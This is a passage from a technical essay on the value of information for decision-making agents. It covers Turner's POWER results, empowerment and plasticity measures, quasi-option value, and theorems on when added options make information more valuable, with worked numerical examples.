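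Theorem A.13 doesn't imply this directly because it requires the swap to leave the full set of options unchanged. An agent that looks also has strategies that respond to the signal, and these have no counterparts among the strategies of an agent that doesn't look. Comparing the two branches directly doesn't require that condition.

The third condition matters when the signal is unreliable. Suppose the diagram is right 85% of the time, and the agent cares which wiring it showed. A prize that the agent would get with probability 0.5 without looking then splits into two outcomes, with probabilities 0.425 and 0.075. Relabelling cannot merge these outcomes, so there is no longer a copy.

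If the diagram is always right, nothing splits, because each prize comes with only one wiring and therefore only one diagram. The result then holds even for goals that depend on everything the agent sees and does, as long as it sees its prize. Turner proved that such goals show no convergence in deterministic environments, and expected nothing interesting in random ones either. The machine is an exception. The agent eventually finds out how the machine was wired even if it doesn't read the diagram, but reading it lets the agent find out before it presses a button.

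### Ties and strict majorities

"At least half" allows an even split. Tarsney's proposition 3, which gives the weak result for the drinks machine, shows that a copy alone can't guarantee more than "at least half", even if the situation containing the copy offers further lotteries.

His counterexample has three outcomes:

| Choice | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
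| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into the first "down" lottery, so going down offers a copy of the "up" lottery, with the outcomes swapped, plus one more lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

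Tarsney's proposition 4 guarantees a strict majority if the copy lies in the interior of the larger set, meaning that the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that cares whether it looked never meets this condition, because once it has looked, it can't give any probability to an outcome in which it didn't.

However, the separate outcomes offer another way to get a strict majority. Suppose the signal helps with at least one goal that values each outcome the same whether or not the agent looked. Swapping the twins leaves this goal unchanged, so it favours looking both before and after the swap, as do goals very close to it. Under Tarsney's conditions on random goals, these goals together have positive probability, and none of them is the swapped version of a goal that favours not looking. A random agent is therefore strictly more likely to look than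 not. This argument doesn't apply to Tarsney's counterexample, because going up and going down lead to the same three outcomes there.

### The average advantage

To see how large the advantage can be, give the machine's four prizes independent utilities, uniform between 0 and 1.

An agent that knows the wiring chooses the better of two prizes, so its average utility is the expected maximum of two uniform draws, which is ⅔.

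An agent that doesn't know the wiring chooses between two lotteries. Each is worth the average of two uniform draws. The probability that such an average is below *m* is

F(*m*) = 2*m*² for *m* up to ½, and 1 − 2(1 − *m*)² for *m* above ½

The better of the two buttons is worth less than *m* only if both are, which has probability F(*m*)². For a quantity between 0 and 1, the mean equals 1 minus the integral of this probability. The integral is 1/40 from 0 to ½ and 1/3 + 1/40 from ½ to 1, so

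blind value = 1 − (1/40 + 1/3 + 1/40) = 37/60

The sighted value is 40/60, so the diagram is worth 1/20 on average. The goals that benefit are those for which the better button depends on the wiring. They make up exactly half of all goals and gain 1/10 on average.

Whether the agent cares about having read the diagram doesn't affect these averages, but it does affect the proportion of agents that read it. If every prize has the same utility with and without reading, no agent has a reason to avoid the diagram. If all eight outcomes have independent uniform utilities, reading is better with probability 1481/2520, or about 59%.

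This is tiny compared with the majority of 10¹⁹⁶ to 1 in the pixel example. It is also less than the majority of 2 to 1, or 67%, that two copies of the blind agent's strategies would guarantee. An agent that reads the diagram has four strategies, because it can choose either button for each wiring, while a blind agent has two. The four strategies seem to form two copies of the blind pair, but they don't meet Turner and Tadepalli's definition of multiple copies, which requires that the swap that produces one copy leave the other copies unchanged. Here, both copies use the same four prizes, so each swap changes the other copy.

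In the pixel example, each additional option for the surviving agent leads to a different history, and any of these histories could be the best. The diagram gives the agent new combinations of the same prizes. Information can still be worth much more for one goal than for another, but the number of strategies it adds is a poor guide to how many goals favour it.

### Losing an action or a step

Suppose the machine has a third button that stops working if the agent stays to read the diagram. A blind agent then has three lotteries with no prizes in common. The looking branch can't contain a copy of all three, because two wirings and two working buttons give it only four prizes. The blind branch can't contain a copy of the looking branch either, because the looking branch has four lotteries, so the swapping argument favours neither branch.

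With uniform utilities, keeping all three buttons while blind gives a slightly higher average than keeping two and knowing how they work. The same calculation with F(*m*)³ gives the blind agent an average of 27/40, or 0.675, while the agent that reads the diagram and keeps two buttons gets ⅔, or about 0.667.

If the agent discounts the future, a delay also removes the copy, as the longer hallway did at the crossroads. Suppose the four prizes are rooms where the agent stays forever, and reading the diagram means first spending one step in another room. With γ = 0.9 and discounted visits rescaled to add up to 1, an agent that presses a button blindly gives 0.5 of its visits to each of two prize rooms. If it reads the diagram and then ignores it, it gives 0.1 to the diagram room and 0.45 to each of the two prize rooms.

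Looking can still be better on average. If the diagram room also has a uniform random reward, an agent that reads the diagram averages

(1 − γ) · ½ + γ · ⅔

This is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, compared with about 0.617 for a blind agent. At γ = 0.5 it is about 0.583, so the delay loses more than the diagram gains. The two values are equal at γ = 0.7. As γ approaches 1, the loss from the delay disappears and the advantage over the blind agent approaches 1/20.

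## Do information-theoretic measures of power count information?

Information-theoretic measures of power count some information, but not in proportion to how useful it is. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. It therefore counts information about the agent's own effects, but can leave out a forecast that would show the agent what to do. *Plasticity* measures how much an agent's observations affect its actions, whether or not the effect helps the agent. Neither measure refers to goals, so neither is enough to show that most goals favour gathering information.

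### Empowerment and sensors

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a universal measure of how good a situation is for an animal or robot. A bacterium benefits from sugar, a chimpanzee from social status and a person from money, and they argue that all three bring more options. Different actions can have the same result, so instead of counting the available actions, they treat the agent as if it were sending itself a message. The agent encodes the message in its actions, and its sensors pick up whatever gets through.

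Let A be a sequence of *n* actions and S the sensor reading that follows. Then

empowerment = max over p(*a*) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σₐ Σₛ p(*a*) · p(*s* | *a*) · log₂ [p(*s* | *a*) / p(*s*)]

I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between the agent's actions and the sensor reading, the average number of bits by which the reading reduces uncertainty about which actions the agent took. It depends on p(*a*), the probability of each action sequence. Empowerment uses the probabilities that maximize I(A; S), and this maximum is the *channel capacity* from actions to sensors. It measures how much influence the agent could have, whether or not the agent acts with those probabilities.

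Suppose an agent can take four actions, each leading to a different place. If its sensor distinguishes all four places, the reading narrows four equally likely actions down to one, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the sensor distinguishes only light places from dark ones, and two places are light, empowerment is 1 bit. If the first sensor goes blank one time in four, empowerment is 1.5 bits. Empowerment changes with the sensor even though the agent can reach the same four places in every case.

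Empowerment thus treats a better sensor as more power by design. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe it as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains that a robot's ability to push a box adds nothing to its empowerment if its sensors can't detect where the box is. Some later work drops this requirement. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) replaces sensor readings with the true state of the environment, and by that definition the four places give 2 bits with any of the three sensors.

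Even in the original version, the extra bit from the better sensor may be useless for making decisions, because the reading comes after the actions. If the agent has no choices left by then, the reading can't change what it does, so its value of information is zero for every goal.

### Barometers and forecasts

If the agent also has a barometer that reports high or low pressure, the combined reading has eight possible values instead of four. But the agent can't affect the weather, and the weather doesn't change where its actions lead, so the pressure reading carries no information about which action the agent took, and empowerment stays at 2 bits.

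Klyubin and colleagues make a similar point about eyes. If an agent lives in permanent darkness and maintaining its eyes takes resources, selection for empowerment would favour losing them. But if the agent can produce a flash that it can see, selection would favour keeping both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash has no other use.

They also point out an exception to the barometer result. Knowing the state of the world can raise empowerment if that state affects what the agent's actions do. For example, suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which does well only in a dry year, or rice, which does well only in a wet one. Both kinds of year are equally likely. An accurate forecast raises the chance of a good harvest from one half to one, so it is worth ½ to a farmer who values a good harvest at 1 and a failed one at 0. Its effect on empowerment depends on what the farmer can see afterwards:

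| What the farmer sees | Empowerment without the forecast | Empowerment with the forecast | Value of the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only whether the harvest is good | 0 bits | 1 bit | ½ |
| Whether the harvest is good, and which crop is in the field | 1 bit | 1 bit | ½ |

In the first row, either crop succeeds half the time, so without a forecast the harvest reveals nothing about what the farmer planted. With a forecast, the farmer can produce a good or a bad harvest at will. In the second row, the farmer can tell wheat from rice even when the crop fails, so the choice between them already carries its maximum of 1 bit without a forecast. The forecast adds nothing to empowerment, although it doubles the chance of a good harvest.

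### Empowerment compared with POWER

Turner and colleagues' POWER gives sensors no value because the agent already sees the whole state, but they prefer it to empowerment for other reasons. Empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of *n*, the number of steps ahead, and doesn't account for the agent's discount rate. In one of their examples, empowerment alternates between two values depending on whether *n* is even or odd, so it has no limit as *n* grows.

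Another of their examples concerns choices along the way. In a version with two rooms at each stage, an agent passes through one of two black rooms and then stays forever in one of two red rooms. Each black room leads to only one red room in the first building and to both in the second. Empowerment is 1 bit in both buildings, whether measured one step ahead or two, because the agent can reach two rooms in either case. But only the second building always lets the agent pick both the better black room and the better red one. With uniform random rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

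Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could be adjusted, perhaps by measuring how much information the agent's actions carry about its whole path. The buildings would then score 1 bit and 2 bits. Turner and colleagues still consider POWER better suited to MDPs because its definition uses the value an agent can attain.

In his 2022 thesis, Turner conjectures that a function of empowerment is a lower bound on POWER, since an agent can at least choose the best of the states it can reach after a given number of steps. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove a similar result in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) for a version of empowerment in which the agent chooses between policies. If there are finitely many states and the distribution of random rewards is symmetric across them, the average reward of the best policy is at least a fixed multiple of the empowerment.

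However, a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the state with more empowerment is better. Ji and colleagues give an example in which an agent that can reliably choose between two final states has 1 bit of empowerment and, with uniform rewards, averages about 0.667. Another agent can aim for any of three final states, reaching the intended one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. It has only 0.66 bits of empowerment but averages 0.675, because the third option raises the average slightly more than the noise lowers it.

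Ji and colleagues prove that the relationship can also fail if the rewards favour some states. The information from actions to later states can then be arbitrarily large while the agent's ability to adapt to new rewards is close to zero.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a robot decides which of a person's actions work. The person has three steps and might have any of four goals. The robot can block all four goals and let the person flip seven switches unrelated to them. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the robot can disable the switches and let the person reach any goal. There are then 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can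 reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches and make every goal unattainable.

### Plasticity

Empowerment measures the information that flows from actions to observations. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define a measure for the opposite direction. For an agent in a particular environment, measured from the start,

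plasticity = Σᵢ I(observations before action *i*; action *i* | earlier actions)

Each term is the number of bits that the observations provide about the agent's next action, beyond what its earlier actions reveal. If an agent sees a fair coin toss at each step and presses a matching button, its plasticity is 1 bit per step. An agent that ignores the coin has zero plasticity. The general definition covers any stretch of time and takes the maximum over a set of environments.

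Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity (Proposition 4.6). They describe agents and environments in the same way, as rules that produce the next symbol from the history so far, so each side's actions are the other's observations. If Alice and Bob play poker, the extent to which Bob's actions influence Alice's is both Bob's empowerment and Alice's plasticity. The proof only has to swap the names, so the result gives neither player a new reason to want information. It does imply that an agent has no empowerment in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions, however capable the agent is.

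### Can an agent have both?

Learning and control can't always grow together. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured over the same stretches of observations and actions, can't add up to more than the maximum information that the observations or the actions could carry, whichever is smaller. If an agent has two possible observations and four possible actions at each of ten steps, the observations can carry at most 10 bits and the actions at most 20, so the sum can't exceed 10 bits.

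The proof shows that the two flows add up to the mutual information between the observations and the actions, given what happened earlier. This sum can't exceed the total uncertainty in either sequence. If the limit is 10 bits and all 10 flow from observations to actions, none can flow from actions to observations.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light follows a coin toss. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light. In the rooms between, each lever is more likely to work than the one to its left. A mouse that stays at the right end has full control but never learns whether the coin has become biased.

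So learning and control don't always grow together, though an agent well below the limit can increase both. Abel and colleagues note that an agent may alternate between periods of high plasticity and high empowerment.

The theorem also concerns the information that actually flows for a given agent, rather than the most that could flow. The difference matters for the robot that reads a map and then turns towards the prize. If the prize is equally likely to be on either side, 1 bit flows from the map to the robot's choice of turn, so its plasticity is 1 bit. Its realised empowerment is zero, because anyone who has seen the map already knows which arm the robot will see next. But reading the map doesn't reduce the robot's control. It could still have turned either way, so its empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense is still 1 bit.

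Even the robot's 1 bit of plasticity depends on how the modeller represents the robot's ignorance. Abel and colleagues point out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment. So if the modeller treats the prize's location as fixed but unknown to the robot, rather than random, reading the map gives the robot no plasticity, even though it is just as useful. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version of the measure based on the agent's beliefs or memory could avoid this problem.

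### Copying noise

To show that plasticity can reach its limit, Abel and colleagues use an agent that copies random observations. All the information that its actions can carry comes from the environment, so its plasticity is as high as possible. The example gives the agent no reason to copy, and the result holds even if the agent gains nothing by it.

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, tested an agent whose only reward was plasticity. The agent could cross a bridge to either a room where it could move freely or one where every action took it to a random square. It went to the random room, where it had the most unpredictable observations to respond to. In a smaller test with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

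Plasticity also doesn't distinguish between using information well and using it badly. Suppose one farmer follows the forecast, a second plants the opposite crop, and a third ignores the forecast and always plants wheat:

| What the farmer does | Plasticity | Chance of a good harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the forecast | 1 bit | 1 |
| Plants the opposite crop | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always plants wheat | 0 bits | ½ |

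The farmer who plants the opposite crop has more plasticity than the one who ignores the forecast, but always loses the harvest. If the farmer wanted the crop to fail, planting the opposite crop would be the best use of the forecast, and the plasticity would still be 1 bit.

This happens because mutual information depends on how reliably one thing indicates another, not on which outcome goes with which action. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about how much a person's path reveals about their goal. In their example, a person has one of two goals and uses one of two interfaces. One interface takes the person to the intended goal 90% of the time. The other swaps the results, so the person never reaches the intended goal. An observer learns 0.9 bits about the goal in both cases.

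## How does the value of information depend on an agent's options?

Options and information often raise each other's value. An option can be worth keeping because the agent will know more by the time it decides, and information can be worthless to an agent with only one available action. But an extra option can also make information less valuable, and an agent may have to give up options to get information, or the reverse.

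### Waiting for news

Economists studied this connection in the 1970s, when they asked how to judge irreversible projects. The usual cost-benefit rule approves a project if its expected value is positive. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that this rule can approve such projects too early.

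Suppose an irreversible project will either pay 10 or lose 8, with equal chance. Building it now is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 = 1, so under the usual rule the agent should build. But if the agent waits for news that reveals the outcome, it can build only if the project will pay, which is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it waits and no news comes, it faces the same gamble, still worth 1, so waiting adds nothing. The OECD likewise lists the chance to learn, along with uncertainty and irreversibility, as a condition for changing the usual rule.

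The *quasi-option value* of waiting is the value of waiting with news minus the value of waiting without news, which is 5 − 1 = 4 here. *Quasi-Option Value and the Expected Value of Information* (Conrad, 1980) equated it with the value of information. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) describes it more precisely as the value of learning, given that the agent postpones the project.

That condition matters when waiting has a cost. In the model that Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, discuss, building early also brings a certain income in the first period. The news still arrives only after that period:

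| Early income | Value of building now | Value of waiting for news | Quasi-option value | Value of the news in the whole decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The last column compares the agent's best plan with news to its best plan without it. With an early income of 3, an agent that expects no news would build now and get 4, so the news raises the value of its best plan only from 4 to 5. With an income of 6, it builds now whether or not news is coming. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that the two measures are distinct, though one bounds the other. In this example, quasi-option value is the upper bound, because it compares waiting with news to waiting without news, and waiting without news may be a bad plan.

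Fisher and Hanemann treat quasi-option value as a correction for a planner who overlooks future information and so compares building now with waiting without learning anything. A tax of 4 on building now would lead this planner to the right decision in all three rows.

The argument also assumes that the news arrives whether or not the agent builds. But an oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil a field holds. Fisher and Hanemann agree with earlier critics that if an agent can learn only by developing, the prospect of learning strengthens the case for some development. In the example above, suppose building a tenth of the project reveals how the rest would turn out. The agent then gets 10 in the good case and loses only 0.8 in the bad one, for an average of 4.6. Without news from any other source, waiting is worth 1, so here the chance to learn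 favors taking an irreversible step.

Jones and Ostroy (1984) generalize the idea beyond single projects in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*. They relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive, and use this to explain why people hold money instead of assets that are harder to sell. The same relationship holds for the project. If the news is right with probability *q*, the project's expected payoff is 18*q* − 8 after good news and 10 − 18*q* after bad news. For *q* between ½ and 5/9, the agent would build even after bad news, so waiting is still worth 1. Above 5/9, waiting is worth 9*q* − 4, which is 3.65 for news that is right 85% of the time and 5 for news that is always right.

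### Whose uncertainty makes options valuable?

Turner and colleagues' models also give options a value, and the arithmetic can be the same. Suppose every agent in a population knows what the project will do, and half of them value the result at 10 while the other half value it at −8. Agents that can choose whether to build get 5 on average and agents that have to build get 1, so the choice is again worth 4.

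However, none of these agents has a reason to wait. Those that like the result build immediately and would pay nothing to keep the option of not building, while those that dislike it never build and would pay up to 8 to keep that option. The average of 4 reflects the theorist's uncertainty about which group an agent belongs to. In the economists' example, a single agent with a known goal would pay up to 4 to postpone its decision.

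The two explanations predict different behaviour once no more information will arrive. An agent that keeps an option only because it expects to learn has no reason to keep it once it knows it will learn nothing more. An agent in Turner's models keeps the options that lead to its favourite outcome, whether or not new information arrives. Observing that a real system preserves its options is therefore not enough on its own to show whether it is waiting for information.

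Expecting to learn more doesn't always make an agent keep more options open. In *Option Value and Flexibility*, Salanié and Treich (2009) use a three-period model to give the exact condition under which future information changes today's choice in a particular direction. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the prospect of learning favours flexibility if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. But adding an option doesn't always make information more valuable.

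### Options that raise or lower the value of news

Consider the project again, with no early income and news that is always right. The table shows what happens when the agent gets one more option, which it can choose instead of building or doing nothing:

| Added option | Payoff in the good case | Payoff in the bad case | Best average without news | Best average with news | Value of the news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
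| None | – | – | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| A larger project | 20 | −28 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| A smaller project | 6 | −1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A guaranteed prize | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The guaranteed prize pays the original project's maximum payoff in both cases, so the agent is better off than before but no longer has any use for the news. The larger project makes the news more valuable. It is too risky to choose without the news, so an uninformed agent's average stays at 1, but it doubles what an informed agent can get.

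Whitmeyer (2026), in *Making Information More Valuable*, gives a general test. Let *p* be the probability of the good case, V(*p*) the best expected utility with the old options, and V̂(*p*) the best expected utility with the new ones. Since the value of information is the average of V after the signal minus V at the present belief, switching to the new options changes it by

average of [V̂ − V] after the signal − [V̂ − V] at the present belief

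This change in the value of information is at least zero for every starting belief and every signal if and only if V̂ − V is convex, meaning that the best expected utility becomes "more convex" as a function of belief. Both V and V̂ are always convex, but their difference may not be.

With the original options, V(*p*) = max(0, 18*p* − 8). The larger project has an expected payoff of 48*p* − 28, which beats the original project when *p* is above ⅔, so V̂ − V = max(0, 30*p* − 20). This difference is convex because it is flat and then rises. With the guaranteed prize instead, V̂ − V = 10 − V(*p*), which is not convex because it is flat and then falls.

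For a single added option, Whitmeyer restates this as a condition on when the agent would use it. The new option must be strictly best at some belief, and the same old option must have been best at every belief where the new one is now best. Whitmeyer calls such an option *refining*. The larger project is refining because it replaces only the original project. The smaller project is not, because it is best when *p* is between 1/7 and 7/11, where it replaces the original project at some beliefs and doing nothing at others. News that would have moved the agent between those two options may now leave it at the smaller project.

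Whitmeyer gives the example of a doctor who can treat an injured hand with a cast or do nothing. If an insurer also starts to cover surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that a bone is broken and displaced, information becomes at least as valuable as before. If the insurer instead covers rehabilitation exercises, some information loses value, because the doctor now has a cautious option that works tolerably under most diagnoses and has less need to know which one is correct.

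De Lara (2025), in *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, adds a condition that Whitmeyer doesn't state. Whenever the new option does at least as well as the old option it partly replaces, it must also do at least as well as all the others. This already follows from Whitmeyer's condition. If it failed at some belief, the new option would tie with the best old option partway along the straight line to that belief from one where the new option is strictly best. By Whitmeyer's condition, that old option would be the one the new option partly replaces. But the new option's lead over that one changes linearly along the line, and it is positive at the start and not negative at the end, so the two can't tie in between.

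The test is demanding because it covers every starting belief and every signal. Suppose the agent can sell the building site for 2 instead of building. This isn't a refining option, and its effect on the value of information depends on what the agent believes. The option to sell lowers the value of perfect news from 3 to 2.4 if the good case has a probability of 0.3, but raises it from 3.2 to 4 if that probability is 0.6.

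A signal has no value to an agent with only one available action, because the agent can't act on it. Giving the agent a second action therefore can't lower the signal's value and may raise it, as energy did in the two-cell universe.

Taking options away almost never makes information at least as valuable as before for every belief and signal. Whitmeyer proves that this happens only if, before the removal, the agent had no use for the options it lost or no use for the ones it kept. Withdrawing the guaranteed prize is an example of the second case, since the agent would never have built the project while the prize was available.

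Whitmeyer also considers agents that choose how much information to buy. For a broad class of information costs, the same convexity condition guarantees that an agent has an optimal plan in which it doesn't buy strictly less than before. With two hidden states, it also has an optimal plan in which it buys at least as much. With three or more, this stronger guarantee holds only in trivial cases, because the agent may switch to buying information about a different question. A doctor who starts to offer surgery might order a test for displacement instead of a test for fractures, and neither test need be a garbling of the other.

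### Taking on more tasks

Most options in the table are mutually exclusive. An agent that takes on another task may instead be able to do both, which makes a large difference to the value of information. Suppose the agent can have the guaranteed prize of 10 in addition to the project. It then gets 10 + 1 = 11 without news and 10 + 5 = 15 with it, so the news is worth 4, as it was before the prize was on offer.

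De Lara's theorem of March 2026 shows that this holds in general. Every signal has at least as much value in decision problem A as in decision problem B, for every starting belief, if and only if A is equivalent to B combined with a separate problem C. In the combined problem, the agent makes a choice in both B and C, neither choice restricts the other, and the two utilities add up. Two problems are equivalent if they have the same best expected utility at every belief.

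One direction is easy to prove. If the choices are separate and the utilities add up, the best expected utilities also add up, and so

value of information in both = value in the old problem + value in the added problem

By Good's theorem, the last term can't be negative.

The converse starts from Whitmeyer's result that V̂ − V must be convex. A continuous convex function of beliefs is the upper envelope of a collection of linear functions, and each linear function is the expected utility of some possible action. So V̂ − V is the best expected utility in some decision problem, and adding this problem to the original one gives V̂.

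The larger project illustrates this. Its V̂ − V was max(0, 30*p* − 20), which is the best expected utility for an agent offered a bet that yields 10 in the good case and −20 in the bad one. Building and also accepting the bet gives 20 or −28, the same as the larger project. The agent could also accept the bet without building, but that is not its best choice at any belief. So offering a larger project has the same effect on the value of information as offering a side bet on the same facts.

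De Lara's 2025 paper proves the same equivalence using sets. Each action corresponds to a list of its utilities in the different hidden states. Each agent's set of lists is expanded to include mixtures of its actions and any list that is no better than an existing one in any state. One agent then values information at least as much as another if and only if the first agent's set can be formed by adding every list in the second agent's set to every list in some third set, with the result expanded in the same way. By the same theorem, the first agent also gains at least as much as the second from replacing a garbled signal with the original.

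De Lara illustrates the difference between "or" and "and" with a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. A diner who chooses a starter and a dessert values information about the restaurant at least as much as one who chooses only a starter. A diner who has to choose between a starter and a dessert may value it more or less than one who chooses only a starter.

By the theorem, when an agent takes on more tasks that depend on the same facts, information about those facts never becomes less valuable to it and often becomes more valuable. The farmer in the previous section valued an accurate forecast at ½ for a single field. With ten fields under the same weather, the forecast is worth 5. If it costs 2, the farmer with ten fields buys it and the farmer with one doesn't. De Lara notes that the theorem also covers a person who makes successive decisions that depend on the same unknown facts, if the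 utilities add up over time. Agents with many tasks or a long future could therefore be willing to pay for information that a narrower agent would ignore, whatever the tasks are for.

Many real workloads don't meet these conditions, though. If two tasks draw on the same budget, a choice in one restricts the other, which partly returns the agent to the "or" case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model meets only half of the requirement, because utility adds up over regions but the regions compete for resources. Utilities may also not add up. If an agent needs only one success and already has a task that is certain to succeed, information about a second task has no value to it.

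### Trading a signal for an action

An agent may have to give up an option to get information, like the agent in the earlier example that lost its third button while it read the wiring diagram. The same comparison can be made for any two equally likely hidden states if each action's utility in each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One agent sees the state and has two actions, and the other has three actions but can't see the state.

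The sighted agent averages ⅔, as before. Each of the blind agent's actions is worth less than *m* with the same probability F(*m*) as in the wiring example: 2*m*² up to ½ and 1 − 2(1 − *m*)² above it. All three are worth less than *m* with probability F(*m*)³, so the best of them averages

1 − ∫ F(*m*)³ d*m*

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. Its lower half, from 0 to ½, is

∫ 8*m*⁶ d*m* = 1/112

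For the upper half, substitute *t* = 1 − *m*, which also runs from 0 to ½:

∫ (1 − 2*t*²)³ d*t* = ½ − ¼ + 3/40 − 1/112 = 13/40 − 1/112

The two halves add up to 13/40, so the blind agent averages 1 − 13/40 = 27/40, or 0.675, slightly more than the sighted agent's 0.667. On average, a third action is worth more here than perfect information about the state.

When the sighted agent has two of the blind agent's three actions, an average measure like POWER ranks the third action above the signal, but counting the goals for which each is better gives the opposite ranking. The signal is strictly better for 11 in 30 random goals, the third action is strictly better for 8 in 30, and the two are equally good for the remaining 11. The average is higher for the third action because its advantage is larger where it is better, about 0.16 on average, compared with about 0.10 where the signal is better.

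The same calculation shows how the value of the signal changes if the blind and sighted agents always have the same number of actions:

| Actions | Blind average | Sighted average | Value of the signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.617 | 0.667 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.075 |
| 8 | 0.788 | 0.889 | 0.101 |
| 50 | 0.912 | 0.980 | 0.068 |

The value of information rises at first because the agent can use what it sees only if it has alternatives to choose from. It peaks at eight actions and then falls, because an agent with many actions is likely to have one that, like the guaranteed prize, does well in both states. In this model, an agent that keeps gaining options eventually has less reason to find out which state it is in.

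## When does more information leave an agent worse off?

An extra resource can't hurt an agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, because the agent can leave it unallocated. Good's theorem relies on the similar idea that an informed agent can still act as if it had learned nothing. But in many cases where the theorem fails, the agent can't leave what it has learned unused. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Finding out who the villain is spoils the novel, so the reader picks the biography instead. The reader can't restore the suspense by deciding to ignore the answer.

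### What a signal costs

Signals take time, energy or computation. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, describe the standard model, in which an agent chooses a signal and a plan for responding to it so as to maximise

expected utility − cost of the signal

A signal that reveals nothing has zero cost, and a signal costs at least as much as any garbling of it. In the most common version, the cost is κ per unit of mutual information between the signal and the hidden state, measured here with natural logarithms.

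Suppose there are two equally likely states and the agent earns 1 for choosing the matching action. If its signal is right with probability *q*, it ends up with

*q* − κ[log 2 + *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*)]

A small increase in accuracy *q* adds 1 per unit to the agent's payoff, but acquiring the extra information subtracts κ log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) per unit. The agent increases *q* until the two are equal, at *q* = e^(1/κ)/(1 + e^(1/κ)).

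| Price κ | Accuracy the agent buys | Amount it spends | What it has left on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| ½ | 88% | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| ¼ | 98% | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The agent never acquires a perfectly accurate signal, because the marginal cost of accuracy rises without limit as *q* approaches 1. It may also acquire no signal at all, as it does at κ = ½ if a safe action yields 0.8 in both states. At κ = ¼, it never takes that safe action and instead acquires a signal that is right 98% of the time.

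An agent may also gather information in several small steps before stopping. In the tiger problem, the agent loses 1 point for each round of listening. If there is no limit on the number of rounds, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard three more roars from one side than from the other, then open the door on the other side. This takes about 4.2 rounds on average and leaves the agent with about 5.2 points. When the agent stops listening, opening the door is worth 9.4 points on average. Certainty would raise this to 10, so another round would lose more points than it could gain.

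An agent gathers less information when acquiring signals uses up resources, but having the option to acquire them doesn't make it worse off if it chooses well, since it can always decline. It loses on average only if it has to acquire a signal or misjudges what the signal is worth.

Acquiring material resources can also be a net loss, so a mining company stops digging when the next tonne of coal costs more to extract than it sells for. However, in a "cheap lunch" the agent eventually gets back everything it put in. An agent that spends energy on a signal never recovers that energy from the signal itself, and can make up for it only by using the signal to reach a better decision.

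An agent can also end up worse off by deliberating forever. Skyrms imagines an agent that always has more free information available and can put off its decision for any finite time. If it always takes the information first, it never acts. Good's theorem compares deciding now with deciding later, so it seems to justify each delay but doesn't cover an agent that never decides. Skyrms concludes that an agent has to evaluate its whole strategy for deliberating, including the chance that it will never reach a decision.

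### Early news and insurance

News can also do harm through other people's reactions. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Jack Hirshleifer (1971) showed that risk-averse people may be willing to pay to keep news from coming out before they trade.

Suppose Ann and Ben know that one of them will have 100 and the other 0, with equal chances. Each person's utility is the square root of the amount they end up with. If they agree beforehand to split the money equally, each gets 50, for a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If a public announcement reveals the winner before they agree, the winner has no reason to share. Before that announcement, each person's expected utility is therefore ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

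A guaranteed 25 also has a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as half of the pooled 50 to prevent the announcement. Once they have a binding agreement to pool, the announcement does no harm.

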